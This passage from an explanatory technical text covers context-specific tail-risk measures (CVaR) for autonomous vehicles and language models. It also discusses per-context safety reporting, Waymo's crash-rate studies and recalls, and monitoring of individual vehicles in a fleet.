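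With CVaR over contexts, as in a search for failing subgroups, some small contexts look dangerous by chance. If the operator divides 10,000 trips of the second vehicle into 200 contexts of 50, the worst 1% of trips will be two contexts, which will almost always have at least one failure each. The estimate is then at least 0.02, more than 20 times the true rate of 0.00085.

Li and colleagues reduce this error by splitting the data. They train a model on one part to predict an episode's cost from its conditions. They then use the model to pick out the worst conditions in the other part, and correct the predicted cost by the average gap between predicted and actual costs in those conditions. The model can use continuous conditions, such as rain intensity, without a list of contexts. But it can't learn much about conditions with hardly any trips, so the operator still needs stratified tests in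 those.

### CVaR within each context

The operator can also calculate CVaR separately within each context and require

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C \mid X = x) \le c_x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

When costs are 0 or 1 and $c_x$ is below 1, this means $q_x \le \alpha\,c_x$, an ordinary per-context limit with a smaller threshold. For example, a CVaR limit of 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the same as a failure-rate limit of 0.005.

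CVaR is more useful when severity varies. Suppose one vehicle has a scrape, with a cost of 5, on 1 in 100 rainy-night trips, and another has a crash, with a cost of 500, on 1 in 10,000. Both have a mean cost of 0.05 per rainy-night trip, but at $\alpha = 0.001$ the CVaR is 5 for the first vehicle and 50 for the second. Estimating CVaR at this level takes a lot of data, because the worst 0.1% of rainy-night trips are only 1 in 200,000 trips overall.

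The limit must apply in each context separately. If the operator averages the within-context CVaRs instead, the result can favour a policy whose failures are concentrated. No context can contribute a CVaR above 1, so once its failure rate passes $\alpha$, further failures there add nothing. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the original vehicle's average is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.07 \times 0.1 + 0.025 \times 0.4 + 0.005 \times 1 = 0.04,$$

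while the second vehicle's is 0.085. By this measure, the vehicle that fails on one rainy-night trip in ten looks less than half as risky as the one that is equally safe everywhere.

Averaging can still hide part of the risk in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one that meets the CVaR limit at every step, but they adjust a single multiplier using an average over stored states, so low CVaR estimates in safe states can offset high ones in dangerous states.

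### Tail risk in language models

Methods for language models differ in the same way. Chittepu and colleagues control costs pooled across all prompts and responses, so their method can't show which prompts the risk comes from either.

An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, calculates CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],$$

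where $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ a random response and $G$ its reward, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. CVaR here means the average of the lowest rewards.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, keep this objective but train one model for a range of $\alpha$, so the user can choose a value later without retraining. They argue that no single value suits every use, since medical advice calls for a small $\alpha$ while creative writing can tolerate a larger one. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model came close to models trained for a single value. Feeding $\alpha$ into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating $\alpha$ in the prompt.

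This objective targets rare bad responses to an ordinary prompt and is less suited to a rare prompt that usually gets a bad response. If responses were only safe or unsafe and $\alpha$ were 0.1, a prompt that gets unsafe responses 10% of the time would score as badly as one that gets them every time. Reducing the second prompt's rate from 100% to 50% would not improve its score. Graded rewards reduce this effect, but good responses to common prompts can still offset bad responses to rare prompts.

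To protect users in acute distress, a developer would have to group conversations by type of user and apply CVaR to the groups' failure rates. If such users account for 0.05% of conversations, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 with a limit of 0.005 would still allow the chatbot to fail in one in ten of their conversations. The developer would need an $\alpha$ of 0.0005 or less, or a separate limit for that group.

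## Reporting by context and monitoring after release

Customers, regulators and insurers see only the results that an operator publishes, not how it trained the vehicle. An average doesn't show them how the vehicle performs on rainy nights. A table with one row for each context lets them check the operator's claim for themselves.

### What to publish

The table below shows such a report for the delivery vehicle, with invented test counts. The operator applies the two-part rule, with an average budget of 0.001 and a ceiling of 0.005 in every context.

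| Context | Share of trips | Failures / trips tested | Failure rate (95% interval) | Limit | Share of all failures | Result | Response if the limit is missed or not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 90% | 2 / 10,000 | 0.0002 (0.00002 to 0.0007) | 0.005 | 21% | Met | Suspend the service |
| Dry night | 7% | 4 / 4,000 | 0.001 (0.0003 to 0.0026) | 0.005 | 8% | Met | Suspend night service |
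| Rainy day | 2.5% | 8 / 2,000 | 0.004 (0.0017 to 0.0079) | 0.005 | 12% | Not shown | Drive more slowly and retest |
| Rainy night | 0.5% | 60 / 600 | 0.1 (0.077 to 0.127) | 0.005 | 59% | **Missed** | Decline all orders |
| Anything else | None so far | 0 / 0 | Unknown | 0.005 | Unknown | Not tested | Decline all orders |
| **All trips** | **100%** | | 0.00085 (0.0006 to 0.0013) | 0.001 | 100% | Not shown | Drive more slowly everywhere |

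The operator should also state where the profile comes from, which months it covers, what counts as a failure, which software version the vehicle ran, and when the operator finalized the list of contexts. It should count declined trips separately.

The last row and the shares of failures use the profile as weights, because rainy nights make up a far larger share of the operator's tests than of trips.

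"Not shown" means that the estimate is within the limit but the interval extends beyond it. This applies to both rainy days and the average. An operator who published only "0.00085 against a budget of 0.001" would be claiming more than the tests support, and would leave out the one result beyond doubt, that the vehicle isn't safe enough on rainy nights.

### Warning signs

A reader who has only the published table can still look for several problems:

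- Rows are missing or empty. If the shares don't add up to 100%, some trips aren't in the table. A context without tests should be marked "unknown", never zero.
- Rows are very broad. A single row for "night or rain" would cover 10% of the delivery vehicle's trips and have a failure rate of 0.0067. That is only a third above the ceiling, although the rainy-night rate is 20 times the ceiling.
- Rates have no intervals or trip counts. "No failures" could mean none in 30 trips, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.
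- The operator chose the contexts after seeing the results. A dated list, published before testing, rules this out. If there isn't one, it helps to compare the rows with those in the previous report and ask why any have changed.

A company can also choose the reporting period after seeing the data, for instance to end it just before a bad month. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, recommends publishing benchmarks in advance and justifying the period. All the authors work for Waymo, a robotaxi company.

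### Waymo's crash rates by hour and day

Waymo has also published one of the few real breakdowns by context. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but for a long time nobody could say how much more often per mile, because police records give the hour of each crash while official mileage figures are annual averages.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, filled this gap with traffic-volume data from the company Inrix. They combined these data with 2023 crash and mileage records from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Traffic volumes show how a county's total mileage divides among the hours, so the human crash rate in a time window $w$ is roughly

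$$\frac{\text{crashes in } w}{\text{total miles} \times \text{share of traffic in } w}.$$

If a window has 1.5% of the miles and 6% of the crashes, for example, its crash rate is four times the average.

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* reports that about 1.5% of human mileage falls between midnight and 4 a.m. Human crash rates in those hours were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends. As with the delivery vehicle's rainy nights, these hours make up too little of the driving for their danger to show in an average.

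The share of miles driven in those hours is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. Waymo's cars also drive more in dense districts, where crashes are more common. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash at 1.41 to 1.71 times the average human rate. Comparing Waymo with that average would therefore have made it look worse than it was.

The study covers 127 million miles driven without a human driver, up to September 2025. Compared with the adjusted human rates, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The 95% interval for the last figure is 78% to 100%. Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

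Waymo's rates of crashes with any injury and of crashes with airbag deployment were significantly lower in every time window. Its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was significantly lower only from midnight to 4 a.m., on both weekdays and weekends, and from 8 p.m. to midnight on weekdays. This doesn't show that the cars did worse at other times, because few such crashes would be expected in each window. According to Waymo's public data hub, human drivers have about 0.21 of them per million miles where Waymo operates, or about 27 in 127 million miles. Spread evenly over twelve four-hour windows, six for weekdays and six for weekends, that would be about two per window. By the rule of three, even a window with no crashes is compatible with an expected three, so a perfect record might not be significant. The night windows reached significance partly because people drive so badly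 at those hours.

All these results are relative to human drivers at the same hour. If people crash four times as often after midnight, a robotaxi that is 82% safer than they are at every hour also crashes four times as often after midnight. A passenger who always travels at 2 a.m. would want to know Waymo's own crash rate at that hour as well as the percentage reduction.

### What the breakdown leaves out

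The hour is an imperfect guide to darkness, since 6 p.m. is light in June and dark in December. It also doesn't indicate whether there was rain, fog or glare, and the study has no rate for rain at night. The study covers only surface streets, so it can't show how the cars perform on freeways.

Waymo's data hub is more recent, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026, but it divides results by city and type of crash, not by hour or weather. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its figures nor those for human drivers include snow. It adds that missing data on human mileage usually prevents a finer comparison.

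Reporting crashes by type helps identify what to fix. Rear-end crashes account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the reduction for them is only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. But crash type is an outcome, so reporting by crash type can't replace reporting by context.

An operator can publish its own crashes and miles for rainy nights even when human mileage in those conditions is missing, because automated vehicles record where and when they drive. The missing mileage is a good reason not to publish a comparison with human drivers, but checking against a fixed ceiling such as 0.005 doesn't require a human benchmark.

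### Independent analysis

Waymo employees carried out the hour-by-hour study. A peer-reviewed journal has accepted it, and Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage behind its hub, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. The hourly results would still be more convincing if independent researchers had produced them.

The best independent check is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the written accounts of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's crashes with police records from the same areas. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate.

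The result supports Waymo's overall claim but not its claim about each hour. It also varies by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 41% of Waymo's 64 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Without mileage by lighting, nobody can tell whether the cars perform worse in the dark or only drive more at night. Only two of the crashes happened on wet roads, which is too few to learn much about rain even with perfect mileage data.

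Even the mileage in this study came from Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to report it. Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage by month, by location and by whether a human supervised the vehicle. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every company, but they still couldn't calculate rates by light or weather unless regulators also asked for mileage under those conditions.

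Without mileage data, researchers can only compare the mix of crashes, as in the dawn-and-dusk study. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) made this comparison for all American operators and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

Jang also found problems in the federal crash data that would affect any report by context. Operators record driverless trips differently. Selecting crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "none" in the driver field returns 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's, because its rival Cruise entered a remote operator instead. The written accounts are also a poor substitute for fixed categories. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but a language model given the operators'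 accounts identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe their own crashes.

The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed accounts of 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 case by case and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Such a review helps show who was at fault, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any condition.

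### Why disclosure isn't enough

The report limits risk only if the operator, a regulator or an insurer has committed to act on it, so the table includes a response for each row. Publishing the rainy-night failure rate of 0.1 doesn't lower it. Some customers may stop ordering on those nights, but pedestrians don't read safety reports and can't opt out of the risk.

Waymo's response to a flooded road is an example of acting on a rare context. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Next Web reported that the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo restricted service the same day at times and places with a higher flood risk, and four days later its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 affected vehicles.

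Waymo acted because the event revealed a failure that would happen again in the same conditions. No average would have prompted this response, because one flooded car hardly changes the crash rate of a fleet that drives millions of miles a month, and the car had no passengers to injure.

The restrictions then proved too weak. In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert, and a Waymo car stopped in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). As with the delivery vehicle's excluded rainy nights, the restriction depends on the operator recognising the conditions in time, and the official alerts were too slow.

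### Monitoring each vehicle

A published table describes the whole fleet over some past period. Popov's method for monitoring vehicles in service deals with a problem that such a table can't show, which is that some vehicles spend far more time than others in dangerous conditions. It combines two kinds of evidence:

1. Each vehicle counts its miles and accidents in each condition and sends the counts to the manufacturer.
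2. The manufacturer pools the counts from all vehicles and estimates the accident rate $\hat q_x$ in each condition, using the Bayesian model described earlier.
3. The manufacturer sends these rates back to every vehicle.
4. Each vehicle $v$ estimates its own profile $\hat p_{v,x}$ from its own miles and calculates its expected accident rate:

$$\hat r_v = \sum_x \hat p_{v,x}\,\hat q_x .$$

If the result is higher than the safety claim allows, the manufacturer can stop that vehicle or warn its owner without recalling the whole fleet.

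Fleet data give the best estimates of accident rates because a single vehicle has so few accidents that estimating the rates from its record alone would take many years. A vehicle's profile, meaning the mix of conditions it drives in, is best taken from its own record, since the fleet's average mix may not match that of any actual vehicle.

Popov illustrates this with the invented, accident-free fleet of five vehicles described earlier. The expected accident rates in the table follow from Popov's figures.

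| Vehicle | Miles in the riskiest condition | Accidents per 1,000 miles, own data only | Accidents per 1,000 miles, fleet's rates and own profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 45 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 45 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Suppose the manufacturer has claimed a rate of at most 2.5. The estimate for the whole fleet is 2.45, so the claim appears to hold, but vehicles 3 and 5 exceed it. Neither has had an accident, and they exceed the claimed rate only because of where they drive.

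In a second version of the example, vehicle 3 has two accidents, one in each of the two conditions where it drives most. With shared data, the estimate for vehicle 1 rises from 1.9 to 2.2, because it sometimes drives in those conditions too. If vehicle 1 relied only on its own record, its estimate would stay at 2.1 and its owner would learn nothing from the accidents.

The same calculation applies to the delivery fleet. If a vehicle based near a hospital makes 3% of its trips on rainy nights, those trips alone add 0.003 to its expected failure rate, three times the whole budget.

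Communication between the vehicles and the manufacturer should be easy, since Popov estimates that each vehicle would exchange a few kilobytes at most once a minute. Recognising driving conditions is harder. A vehicle that mistakes rainy nights for dry ones underestimates its own risk and corrupts the rates that all the others receive. The method also assumes that vehicles differ only in where they drive, so a van with a misaligned camera would get the same rates as the rest of the fleet until it crashed.

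### When to act

Popov points out that safety-critical industries often review their systems once a year or less often, and that this delay is a risk. An operator can respond faster by deciding before release which events will trigger action and what that action will be.

#### The mix of trips changes

The operator can detect a change in the share of trips made in each context before anyone is hurt, because it only has to count trips. The original delivery vehicle exceeds its average budget once rainy nights pass about 0.65% of trips, so the trigger for a response should be lower, perhaps 0.6%. A fleet with 10,000 trips a day would normally make about 1,500 rainy-night trips a month, and 1,800 at the trigger. Rain varies from month to month, so the operator should also check the forecast and the same month in earlier years. In response, the operator could decline some orders or move vehicles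 to drier districts.

#### A context exceeds its limit

Suppose the engineers have improved the vehicle and returned it to service on rainy nights, with the ceiling of 0.005 failures per trip. The fleet makes 600 such trips in about 12 days, and a vehicle exactly at the ceiling would have three failures on average over those trips. The operator might suspend rainy-night service as soon as seven occur.

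With this rule, a fleet exactly at the ceiling would be suspended in about 3% of these periods, or roughly once a year. If the failure rate rose to 0.02, the rule would catch it within 12 days about 95% of the time. If the rate went back to 0.1, seven failures would take only about 70 trips. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but interrupt the service more often. After a serious injury, the operator shouldn't wait for the count to reach the threshold.

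#### Something happens in a context that isn't on the list

One event in a context that isn't on the list is enough to justify restricting the service, because the operator has no failure rate for that context to compare it with. It makes sense to restrict the service the same day and investigate afterwards, as Waymo did after the first flood. The operator then adds the context to the list, estimates its share of trips and tests the system in it.

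#### The software changes

An update can create a failure in one context while leaving the average almost unchanged. After a software release on 20 August 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive on past stopped school buses while the buses' lights were still flashing and their stop arms were still extended. According to a recall report published by NHTSA, the release changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. The software in some cars then determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move out of its way. The feature designed to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles was older and had not caused this problem before the release.

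After each update, the operator should repeat the tests in every context that the change could affect, and watch those contexts more closely for the first few weeks.

#### Lifting a restriction

The operator also needs a rule for ending a suspension, or commercial pressure will determine when it ends. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

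Before the delivery vehicle returns to driving on rainy nights, it should pass a test at least as strict as the one that first allowed it to, and every trip in the new test should use the new software.
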